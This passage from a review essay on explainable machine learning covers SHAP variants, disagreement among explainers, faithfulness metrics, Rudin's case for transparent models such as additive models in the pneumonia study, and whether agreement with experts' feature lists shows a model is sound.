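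Observational SHAP may sometimes better match an expert's list of risk factors, because the list describes the disease, not the model. But the matching features could include some that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues recommend that most explanations be true to the model, since their purpose is usually to explain it.

Both rules have practical problems. Interventional SHAP tests the model on patients who could not exist, such as a very heavy person with a tiny waist, and the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. Observational SHAP must estimate which values go together, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that its scores can be counterintuitive when data are sparse. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that the choice between them is still controversial.

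### One function, two trees

TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for trees, has an interventional option and an older, path-dependent one. The path-dependent option was meant to approximate the observational rule using only the number of training cases that went down each branch. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that in general it matches neither the observational nor the interventional rule, however large the dataset. They present two decision trees that compute the same function, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently for each.

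The fever-and-cough tree can show why. It still gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, but now the symptoms tend to occur together. Of 100 patients, 40 have both, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 40 have neither, so the average score is 32.

Suppose the tree tests fever first. If only the fever is known, the patient reaches the cough test. Of the 50 patients with a fever, 40 also have a cough, so the expected output is 0.8 × 80 = 64. If only the cough is known, the method gets stuck at the fever test. It splits the patient between the two branches in proportion to all the training cases, half each, and arrives at 0.5 × 80 = 40. This ignores the fact that 80% of patients with a cough also have a fever. The SHAP values for a patient with both symptoms are then:

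*φ*(fever) = ½ (64 − 32) + ½ (80 − 40) = 16 + 20 = 36

*φ*(cough) = ½ (40 − 32) + ½ (80 − 64) = 4 + 8 = 12

If the tree tests cough first, the same calculation gives 12 to fever and 36 to cough:

| Method | Fever tested first (fever, cough) | Cough tested first (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 36, 12 | 12, 36 |
| Interventional SHAP | 24, 24 | 24, 24 |
| Observational SHAP | 24, 24 | 24, 24 |

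A doctor who considers fever the more important sign would agree with path-dependent TreeSHAP's explanation of one tree but not the other. The two trees give every patient the same prediction, so this mismatch comes from the explainer.

The problem disappears when the features are independent, so it cannot explain the credit SHAP gave X1, X2 and X3 in Dunn and colleagues' experiment. In a boosted model, TreeSHAP adds up the values from all the trees, so the distortions may partly cancel. An analyst can check this by running both options on the same model.

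The interventional option depends only on the function the trees compute. It is now the software's default, but it needs a background sample of cases to supply the unknown values. The software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 cases, and a small sample makes the scores less precise. Filom and colleagues work for Discover Financial Services, an American lender. US law requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons for a rejection, so a change in the order of features could change what an applicant is told.

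### When explainers disagree

Analysts often compare several explainers, hoping the explanations will match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one explainer to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

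Krishna and colleagues then measured agreement with six scores, including the feature agreement and rank agreement described earlier. Their tabular data covered criminal defendants (seven features) and German loan applicants (20 features). They explained boosted trees with only LIME and Kernel SHAP, because the four other explainers need gradients, which trees do not have. On the defendants' data, Kernel SHAP covered every possible group of features, so its values had no sampling error.

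Explainers generally disagreed more on the loan data than on the defendants' data. They disagreed about as much on boosted trees as on random forests. The boosted trees got only 69% of the loan cases right. In the standard version of that dataset, 70% of applicants are good risks, so predicting "good" for everyone would do about as well, and the explainers were describing a model that had learned little of use.

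LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME reports slopes and SHAP reports contributions relative to the average. Suppose that near one patient a model adds 3 points for each step in age and 1 for each step in blood pressure. The patient is of average age, and her blood pressure is two steps above average. LIME's slopes are 3 for age and 1 for blood pressure, while SHAP gives 0 to age and 2 to blood pressure. LIME shows what would change the prediction, and SHAP shows what made this patient different from the average. A doctor explaining why this patient is at risk would probably mention her blood pressure, which is closer to SHAP. If asked which risk factors have the strongest effect, the doctor might say age, which is closer to LIME.

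In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of a neural network and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they gave three main reasons for their choice. A third of the time they preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper. In 32% of cases they chose the explanation that fitted their intuition, and in 23% they chose LIME or SHAP because the data were tabular.

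If an analyst chooses an explainer by intuition, trying several and keeping the one that looks most sensible, its agreement with an expert in a later test is partly a result of that choice. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the explainer before seeing the expert's list.

Agreement between explainers is also limited evidence that they are right. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks both to predict accurately and to make explainers agree. On Californian housing data, the share of feature pairs that LIME and another explainer ranked in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, while accuracy fell slightly. Schwarzschild and colleagues regard such agreement as a sanity check and do not claim that it makes a model more interpretable. They also note that explainers already agree strongly about XGBoost on many tabular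 datasets, so disagreement may be less of a problem for boosted trees than for neural networks.

### Conflicting measures of faithfulness

When explainers disagree, an analyst could measure which one is more faithful to the model. But Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They consider three:

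- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation names. The explanation is better if the model's score for its prediction hardly drops.
- Comprehensiveness removes the named features and keeps the rest. The explanation is better if the score drops a lot.
- Infidelity uses the explanation's scores to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. The explanation is better if the errors are small.

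Suppose a patient has a positive blood test, a fever and a cough, and a model gives her a 90% probability of a disease. With the positive test alone, the probability is 60%, and adding just one symptom doesn't change that. Without the positive test, the probability is 80% with both symptoms and 20% with either one alone. One explanation includes only the blood test, and another includes only the fever.

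| Explanation | Drop when only this feature remains | Drop when only this feature is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 90% − 60% = 30 points | 90% − 80% = 10 points |
| Fever | 90% − 20% = 70 points | 90% − 60% = 30 points |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things, so both can be calculated correctly and still rank the features differently. The blood test ranks higher on sufficiency because it supports the prediction better on its own, but the fever ranks higher on comprehensiveness because without it the cough has no effect, so the probability falls further.

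*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises the same difficulty for tabular data, where there are so many measures that users are unsure how to proceed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which changes to the input to test, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. They think the setting has to justify those choices. As an example, they examine one bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons in a notice to a rejected applicant. The law and the purpose of the notice justify some of the method's choices but leave others open.

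When comparing an explanation with an expert's reasoning, the analyst can choose between sufficiency and comprehensiveness based on what the expert claims. Sufficiency is the natural measure if she says that certain findings are enough for a diagnosis, while comprehensiveness fits better if she says that she would change her mind without them. Both require the analyst to "remove" a feature from a table, usually by replacing it with an average or a random value, and the result can depend on the replacement.

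### What one explanation can reveal

Even a correct explanation may tell the reader very little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an "explanation" that is perfectly accurate but useless because it only repeats the prediction.

The test by Günther and colleagues compares what a reader knows before and after seeing an explanation. The reader begins with a set of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. A prediction rules out every function that gives a different output for that case. The explanation then rules out the functions that would receive a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it makes the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set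 can fit random labels, a standard measure called Rademacher complexity.

A linear model's slopes and its output for one case determine the whole function, so an explanation that gives the slopes is highly informative. SHAP is not informative for decision trees when they can be any depth, because a few scores for one patient barely limit what a very deep tree could predict for other patients. It becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow.

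How much SHAP reveals about boosted trees depends partly on the depth of the trees. If every tree contains only one test, each depends on a single feature and their sum is a generalised additive model. SHAP can recover the curves of such a model, so its scores for one patient are also informative about others. Deeper trees can add complicated interactions, and a sum of hundreds of shallow trees is equivalent to one very deep tree. But the number and depth of the trees still limit which functions the model can represent, so the result for trees of any depth does not settle how informative SHAP is for a typical XGBoost model.

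The theorem also concerns one explanation of one prediction, so it applies most directly to a doctor who sees a single patient's explanation and assumes that the model will treat the next patient similarly. Many comparisons with experts average the SHAP values of hundreds of patients, which reveals more about the model. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the case.

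### Explanations mistaken for facts about the data

A faithful explanation describes the model, whereas experts usually describe how the outcome itself depends on the features. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers often confuse the two. About 42.5% of the 181 business studies it reviewed treated SHAP or LIME explanations as evidence about the world. One of these studies interpreted SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer.

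Wang and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data with known rules. They checked whether SHAP and LIME gave the right direction for each feature's effect and ranked the features correctly by importance. The explanations often looked reasonable on average. They matched the rules only when the model predicted accurately, but even then some were badly wrong. Correlation between features reduced the explanations' accuracy the most, while other complications in the data, such as interactions, mattered much less.

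With weight and waist, for instance, accuracy gives an analyst no reason to prefer the model that uses the feature the cardiologist named.

Wang and colleagues propose comparing the explanations of many models that predict about equally well. In their simulations, the more similar these explanations were, the more closely they matched the true rule, especially in the order of feature importance. Agreement among the models' predictions was less useful. The comparison requires neither an expert list nor the true rule, so an analyst can use it on real data. If the top five features change whenever XGBoost is retrained on a slightly different sample, an expert's disagreement with one of those lists is weak evidence against the model. If postcode stays near the top in every accurate model, its rank is less likely to be due to chance, and the analyst has more reason to investigate its link to the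 disease.

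## Do transparent models use features that experts accept?

When a transparent model relies on postcode and an expert would not, the cause must lie in the model or the data, because no separate explainer could have misreported the model. A transparent model still learns from the same records as a black box and can pick up the same odd patterns.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same function in a readable form, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which.

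An explanation that reproduces a model's predictions may still name the wrong features. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in American data, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A second model could use race to reproduce many of these predictions, and race would then appear to be the reason for them, although the first model never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

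Rudin's argument works best against an explainer that imitates the black box everywhere, such as the rules from GLocalX. LIME only has to match the black box near one case, so it can be accurate there without reproducing the whole model. SHAP values don't predict anything for other cases, so they have no predictions that could conflict with the model's. Rudin's other complaint, that explanations leave out too much, is more relevant to SHAP and fits the finding by Günther and colleagues that a few scores for one patient reveal little about a very complicated model.

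Rudin's claim about faithfulness does not imply that transparent models reason as people do. If a scorecard adds five points for a certain postcode, a cardiologist can see exactly how it calculates the score but could still reject the use of postcode.

Some transparent models do look as if a person had written them. One that Rudin presents predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if any of three conditions holds:

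- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can see immediately that the rules treat young men and young women differently and ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and she may object to both. According to Rudin, COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but many judges may not know this and so couldn't object to it.

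### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients, because of what a simpler model had shown.

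That model consisted of if-then rules learned from the data. One rule gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. The records showed how patients fared after treatment, whereas a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without treatment. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

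The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care, and a neural network could then have treated pregnancy as protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

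Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to one of these datasets with a generalised additive model. It covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died, and had 46 features. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their most accurate version had 56 graphs, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. They also tried the same methods on a much larger dataset about readmission to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

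| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models predicted pneumonia deaths slightly better than the black boxes, and the version with feature pairs predicted readmission as well as boosted trees. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), reports that the pneumonia model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

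The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, which was clear from its asthma graph. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. Other graphs agreed with medical knowledge. For example, the model predicted higher risk when blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was above 50, and doctors regard levels above 30 as a possible sign of kidney damage or heart failure.

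Some odd shapes came from how staff recorded the data. The heart-rate graph did not distinguish among rates from 40 to 120 because the data had no values in that range. Staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered them as 0, as they had for 91% of patients.

An additive model is easy to edit because its prediction is the sum of separate graphs. A doctor can delete the asthma graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. Boosted trees have no single place to make such a change.

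A doctor who edits the model's asthma value has to rely on judgement, because the data cannot show how much asthma would raise the risk without intensive care. The edited model may also score slightly worse on the test patients, because the asthmatics among them received the same intensive care. Removing the feature and retraining is less reliable than deleting its graph from the trained model, because the retrained model can learn part of the same pattern through a correlated feature such as chronic lung disease.

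In this case, transparency made the mismatch visible but did not prevent it. The rule-based model, logistic regression and the additive model all learned that asthma lowers the risk. A comparison of feature lists might have counted asthma as a match, since a doctor would probably name it as a risk factor and such comparisons ignore whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

SHAP could probably have revealed the asthma pattern in a black box too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and concedes that an explainer would also have exposed this. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who checks them all has seen every pattern it learned.

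### Equally accurate models with different curves

A doctor who has checked every graph in an additive model still can't assume the graphs describe the disease, because an equally accurate additive model might have different graphs. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models on ten datasets using several algorithms. The most accurate algorithms had similar accuracy but often produced different graphs.

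On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, one model showed no effect of race on the risk of another arrest, while a slightly less accurate model showed a strong effect. The second model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, but a third showed no effect of length of stay. Someone who saw only one of these models could read it correctly and still draw a conclusion that another model contradicts.

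Part of the difference comes from how an algorithm divides credit among correlated features. The standard EBM goes through the features in turn and adds a small tree for each, so every feature can contribute. Chang and colleagues also made a greedy version that always picks the feature that reduces the error most. It gives little or no weight to a feature whose information other features already carry. Its curve for race is flat, but the model could still be using information about race through a correlated feature such as postcode.

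The greedy version also tended to predict less well for small groups. For the Florida defendants, the losses (lower is better) were:

| Group | Number of people | Standard EBM | Greedy EBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | +0.5% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | +0.7% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.0% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | +6.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −2.3% |

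Groups of 31 and 11 people are too small to support firm conclusions, and the smaller group did better with the greedy version. The evidence from US census data on income is a little stronger. The greedy version's loss there was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

One of Rudin's formulas for building sparse models helps to explain why rare groups can lose out. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

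error + *λ* × size

where the error is the share of wrong predictions in the training data, the size is the number of rules or leaves, and *λ* is the price of each one. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The 31 Asian defendants are 0.5% of the total, so even a rule that corrected every mistake about them would not be worth its price. An expert who knew that a rare condition was dangerous would find it missing from such a model.

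A curve that looks natural can also be less accurate than a strange one, so a doctor choosing by appearance might well choose the less accurate model. In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, Chang and colleagues examined a measure of how well patients' lungs pass oxygen into the blood. The EBM showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332, which makes no medical sense. The drop appeared because staff usually did not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A smoother type of additive model could not fit this drop, so it underestimated the risk for patients with values between 300 and 600.

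With three or more possible outcomes, models that make identical predictions can have different curves. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, drew six sets of curves for three outcomes. In one set every curve rose and in another every curve fell, yet all six gave the same probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the outcomes' scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 4, 5 and 6, so adding the same curve to every outcome doesn't change any prediction. After training, the researchers convert the curves into a version in which they rise and fall with the probabilities.

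### Choosing a model that experts accept

Rudin sees the variety of good models as an opportunity. Models that are nearly as accurate as the best one form what she calls the Rashomon set. When many different models fit the data about equally well, this set is large and probably includes a few simple ones. She offers this as a likely reason why accurate transparent models exist in so many fields, but doesn't claim that one always exists. A large set also lets experts choose a model whose features they accept. In the earlier example, a cardiologist who thinks of weight, not waist circumference, as the risk factor can choose the model that uses only weight and lose almost no accuracy.

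A match obtained this way is weak evidence about the data. It shows that a model the cardiologist accepts can fit the data, but a model she would reject may fit just as well. Finding that no accurate model had the shape she expected would be more informative.

An analyst can build an expert's knowledge into the training instead of choosing among finished models. The most common way is a monotonicity constraint, which requires the prediction never to fall (or never to rise) as a feature increases. Suppose a drug's complication rate is 10% at a low dose, 20% at a medium dose and 16% at a high dose, with equal numbers of patients at each. An unconstrained curve would follow these figures and dip at the end. If the curve may never fall, the best fit is 10%, 18% and 18%, with the two rates that are in the wrong order replaced by their average.

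The constraint removes the dip but leaves its cause unknown. If patients on the high dose had fewer complications because nurses watched them more closely, the true risk of that dose may be well above 18%. Similarly, if the pneumonia model were constrained so that asthma could not lower the predicted risk, the best fit would give asthma no effect. That is less dangerous than the original rule, but it would still understate the risk for a patient with asthma who would otherwise go home.

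Rudin also mentions building models to use features experts have named over others, as long as this lowers accuracy only slightly. A sparse linear model could do this by applying a smaller penalty to features on the experts' list. Comparing the model's features with the same list afterwards would be circular.

Neither kind of constraint requires a transparent model. XGBoost can reject any split that would break a monotonicity rule. Its prediction is based on the sum of its trees' outputs, so if no tree's output falls as the dose rises, the prediction doesn't fall either. An expert who specifies the direction of an effect in advance can therefore enforce it in a black-box model. Transparency is more useful for effects that nobody thought to specify.

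### Checking the curves

To find such effects, someone has to examine every curve, which can be difficult. In the pneumonia model, the risk for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until 67 and then rises faster until 90. A doctor would probably accept this pattern. But the curve also jumps at 67 and 85 and drops at about 100, and the doctor would have to decide whether each change reflects the disease, the care that patients receive or chance.

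*BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the graphs for pairs of features in current additive models are often too irregular for anyone to interpret or compare with domain knowledge. It proposes a model that limits the graph for each pair to a simple shape with a single peak. On six datasets, this model predicted about as well as standard additive models without feature pairs and nearly as well as those with them. This suggests that many of the irregularities add little accuracy, although no experts checked the graphs in this test. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from simple rules, warns users not to treat the learned cut-offs as diagnostic thresholds until experts in the field have validated them.

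Language models might take over some of this work. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 examine an additive model of the pneumonia data. They gave it one curve at a time, as a list of ranges and values, and told it to look for abnormal patterns. GPT-4 summarised each curve, then combined the summaries into a list of surprises for the whole model. Because the curves make up the whole model, GPT-4 could work from the model itself, unlike GPT-5.4 in *XAI-Arena*.

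Some of GPT-4's objections were reasonable. One was that the predicted risk fell when creatinine, another waste product, rose above about 5, although high levels usually mean that the kidneys are failing. GPT-4's possible explanations were that there were too few such patients or that they received more intensive care. Another objection was that some albumin levels were negative, which is impossible.

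Other objections from GPT-4 were doubtful. It flagged as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, because high blood pressure is usually dangerous. But doctors treat low blood pressure as a warning sign in pneumonia, so they would expect roughly this curve. Asthma was not among the six features GPT-4 listed as most surprising, although it is the best-known surprise in these data. Lengerich and colleagues also found that one of GPT-4's comments could refer to three different parts of the albumin curve.

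Another mistake shows how easily a reader can misinterpret an additive model. When the researchers asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 found the right value on the age curve, 0.29, but wrongly converted it into a 57.2% probability of death. The researchers accepted this answer as correct, but 0.29 is only what age adds to the patient's total score. About 11% of all patients died, and adding 0.29 to that average risk on the model's scale gives about 14%.

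Lengerich and colleagues call their results preliminary. They are confident that GPT-4 was not trained on the pneumonia data, which are not public, but its training data may have included papers about models fitted to them. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes. To test this, researchers would need to compare the problems these models flag with those identified by doctors who had examined the same curves independently.

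### The cost in accuracy

Transparent models may be less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that they always are, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Her team improved the predictions more by interpreting the results and using what they learned to correct the data. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers asked for a black box and an explanation of it, but an additive model performed just as well as a black box and won a prize.

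In other comparisons, the performance gap between transparent and black-box models varies widely. In their 2019 study of additive models, Zhang and colleagues compared an EBM without pairs of features with boosted trees on five datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each possible outcome. The boosted trees led by at most 0.025 on four datasets. On the fifth, on types of forest, they scored 0.938 and the EBM only 0.538. The researchers attribute such gaps to interactions between features, which an additive model without pairs cannot represent. XGBoost also clearly beat an EBM in the lung cancer study by Duell and colleagues.

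The largest recent benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets, comparing them only with one another. For numerical outcomes, the best methods were EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and dataset properties did not help predict which would do best. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but notes that boosted trees generally do better than neural networks.

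The accuracy lost by choosing a transparent model therefore has to be measured on the data at hand. One of Rudin's proposals would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether the loss was substantial or close to zero.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether experts will accept the features it uses, and none of these benchmarks measured acceptance. Transparent models also vary widely, including in how many features they use. The small pancreatic cancer tree scored low against the oncologists mainly because it used few features, while an EBM may use them all.

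### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of post-hoc explanation question Rudin's first step, that we cannot trust an explanation that is wrong somewhere. Scientists often learn from models they know are false in some ways. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, yet predicts gas pressure well under ordinary conditions. On this view, LIME does something similar when it treats a curved function as a straight line near one patient and leaves out features that hardly matter there.

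*Position* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods in scientific research under a standard of "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within limits that its users state openly. The paper adds that human experts, too, often explain their decisions only afterwards, and people trust them because their judgement has proved reliable.

The comparison with the gas law holds only if users know where the approximation fails. Engineers know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, but a doctor looking at a LIME explanation usually doesn't know how much a case can differ from her patient's before LIME's linear approximation stops fitting the model.

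Oh and Rudin also consider different uses for explanations. A biologist who learns from SHAP that a gene matters to a model can test the gene in the laboratory, and if the explanation is wrong, she has wasted an experiment. Rudin writes about decisions on bail or treatment, where a judge or doctor has to act on the explanation and may have no chance to test it first. One can consistently accept post-hoc explanations in the first situation and reject them in the second.

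Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, criticise both inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explainers. They argue that many supposedly transparent models are only partly transparent. Some neural networks, for example, have a readable final step that combines the outputs of parts nobody can read. They add that many companies lack the expertise to build their own transparent models and find that basic ones, such as decision trees, predict too poorly. They also argue that post-hoc explainers have no control over the model, which makes faithful explanations very hard to produce. The objection about partial transparency hardly applies to a scorecard or a short decision tree, and the one about accuracy is weaker for tabular data, where additive models often do well.

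Madsen and colleagues describe three alternatives: designing models whose explanations are easy to test for faithfulness, training models so that their explanations become faithful, and building models that produce an explanation along with each prediction. All three aim at faithfulness, but their explanations could still include features that an expert would reject.

An experiment with images shows that a transparent model's explanation may not point to the features a person would use. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) built neural networks that give each part of an image a weight and then add up the weighted parts to make the prediction, so the explanation is a step in the computation. One version classified simple shapes very accurately, but its weights were hardly better than chance at showing where the shapes were. The researchers found that the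 network had computed the answer early on and then produced weights that added up to it. Other versions, with a design better suited to images, put most of the weight on the shapes.

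## Does a match show that the explanation is true or the model sound?

A match score compares an explanation with an expert's list of features. The calculation doesn't use the model, so an explanation can score perfectly while misrepresenting how the model works. This is the main objection to judging explanations by how human they look.

### Four combinations of model and explainer

Suppose a cardiologist names blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking as the three features that matter most for heart disease. A sensible model relies on those three, while a shortcut model relies on hospital ward, postcode and blood pressure because most of the heart patients in its training data were on one ward.

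An analyst tries two explainers on both models. The faithful explainer always reports the three features that the model relies on most. The other is a fake that ignores the model and lists blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking every time. Their feature agreement with the cardiologist is:

| Model | Faithful explainer | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Shortcut | 1/3 | 3/3 |

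The fixed list has a perfect average score, while the faithful explainer averages 2/3. An analyst who chose by score would pick the fixed list, which reveals nothing about either model. The faithful explainer scores lower only because it exposes the shortcut, which is what the hospital most needs to know.

An unfaithful explainer can also score low. One that picked features at random would usually miss the cardiologist's three, whichever model it was supposed to explain. So an unfaithful explanation can score high or low for either model, while a faithful one scores high for a sensible model and low for a shortcut model.

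Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, present the same four combinations. They give an unfaithful explanation of a sensible model a low score in their table, but "uncertain" would be more accurate because, as they point out, an edge detector would score well on a common test of agreement with people, even though it only traces the outlines in a picture and doesn't use the classifier.

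### The same predictions with a different score

Wang and Wang also showed how much a match score can change when a model's predictions stay the same. They trained a sparse linear model to recognise handwritten digits. The model scores each of the ten digits by multiplying every pixel's value by a weight and adding the results, and it predicts the digit with the highest score. Each product is that pixel's contribution to the score, so the explanation is exact.

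They then drew a box around each digit and played the pointing game, which here checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside the box. It did for every image. Next, they changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel and added the same amount to each of the ten digits' scores. If an image scores 5 as a seven and 3 as a one, adding 10 to both gives 15 and 13, and the model still predicts a seven. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%.

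Both explanations were faithful, so the drop came from the model. Wang and Wang conclude that analysts should attribute a mismatch to the model rather than the explanation. This is right for an exact explanation like theirs, but SHAP and LIME can misrepresent a model. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, allows that a mismatch may come from either the model or the explanation.

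The digit experiment is also rather artificial, because the corner pixel never affects the predicted digit. If the explanation had instead shown why the model preferred a seven to a one, by subtracting the contributions for a one from those for a seven, the corner pixel would have cancelled out. The two models would then have had the same explanation and the same score.

A second demonstration used an untrained version of VGG-16, a standard image network, which classified only 0.1% of ordinary photographs correctly. Wang and Wang then altered each photograph to push the network towards the right answer, keeping the changes too small for a person to notice. The untrained network now got 99.96% right, compared with 72% for a trained network on ordinary photographs. In effect, the alterations had encoded the right answer in each photograph.

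Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular explainer for image networks, highlighted the objects much more precisely for the trained network than for the untrained one. A match score would count the untrained network's less precise heatmaps against Grad-CAM, even though that network has had no chance to learn what the objects look like.

### Objections to plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. People could recognise a faithful explanation only if they already understood the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations doesn't test faithfulness either, because annotators mark what the model should have used.

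They add that explanations should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. If a model misses a heart attack, a useful explanation shows what caused the error. That explanation probably won't resemble a cardiologist's reasons for the correct diagnosis, so it would get a low match score.

Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A rejected loan applicant who asks for an explanation wants to understand how the lender's model reached the decision, but developers who design explanations to be convincing aim to persuade her that the decision was right.

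*Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) also opposes using plausibility as a criterion. When people explain their decisions to each other, a sensible explanation usually comes with a correct decision, so listeners use the explanation to help judge the decision. If developers make explanations sound sensible whether or not the prediction is correct, users can no longer judge predictions this way and may trust the model too much.

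These are objections to choosing or designing explainers by how well they match human reasoning. An analyst can still learn about the model from a match if there is separate evidence that the explainer is faithful.

### When a match is evidence about the model

Suppose a hospital is considering 100 models, of which 70 are sensible and 30 rely on shortcuts. For the sensible models, the explanation always matches the cardiologist's list. For a shortcut model, the explainer either reports the shortcut or, if it is unfaithful, gives the cardiologist's list anyway. The value of a match then depends on how often the explainer reports the shortcut:

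| Shortcuts reported | Sensible models that match | Shortcut models that match | Share of matching models that are sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Half | 70 | 15 | 82% |
| 90% | 70 | 3 | 96% |
| All | 70 | 0 | 100% |

If the explainer never reports shortcuts, the hospital learns nothing from a match, because the chance that the model is sensible stays at 70%, the share of sensible models overall. If it reports 90% of shortcuts, a match is strong evidence that the model relies on sensible features.

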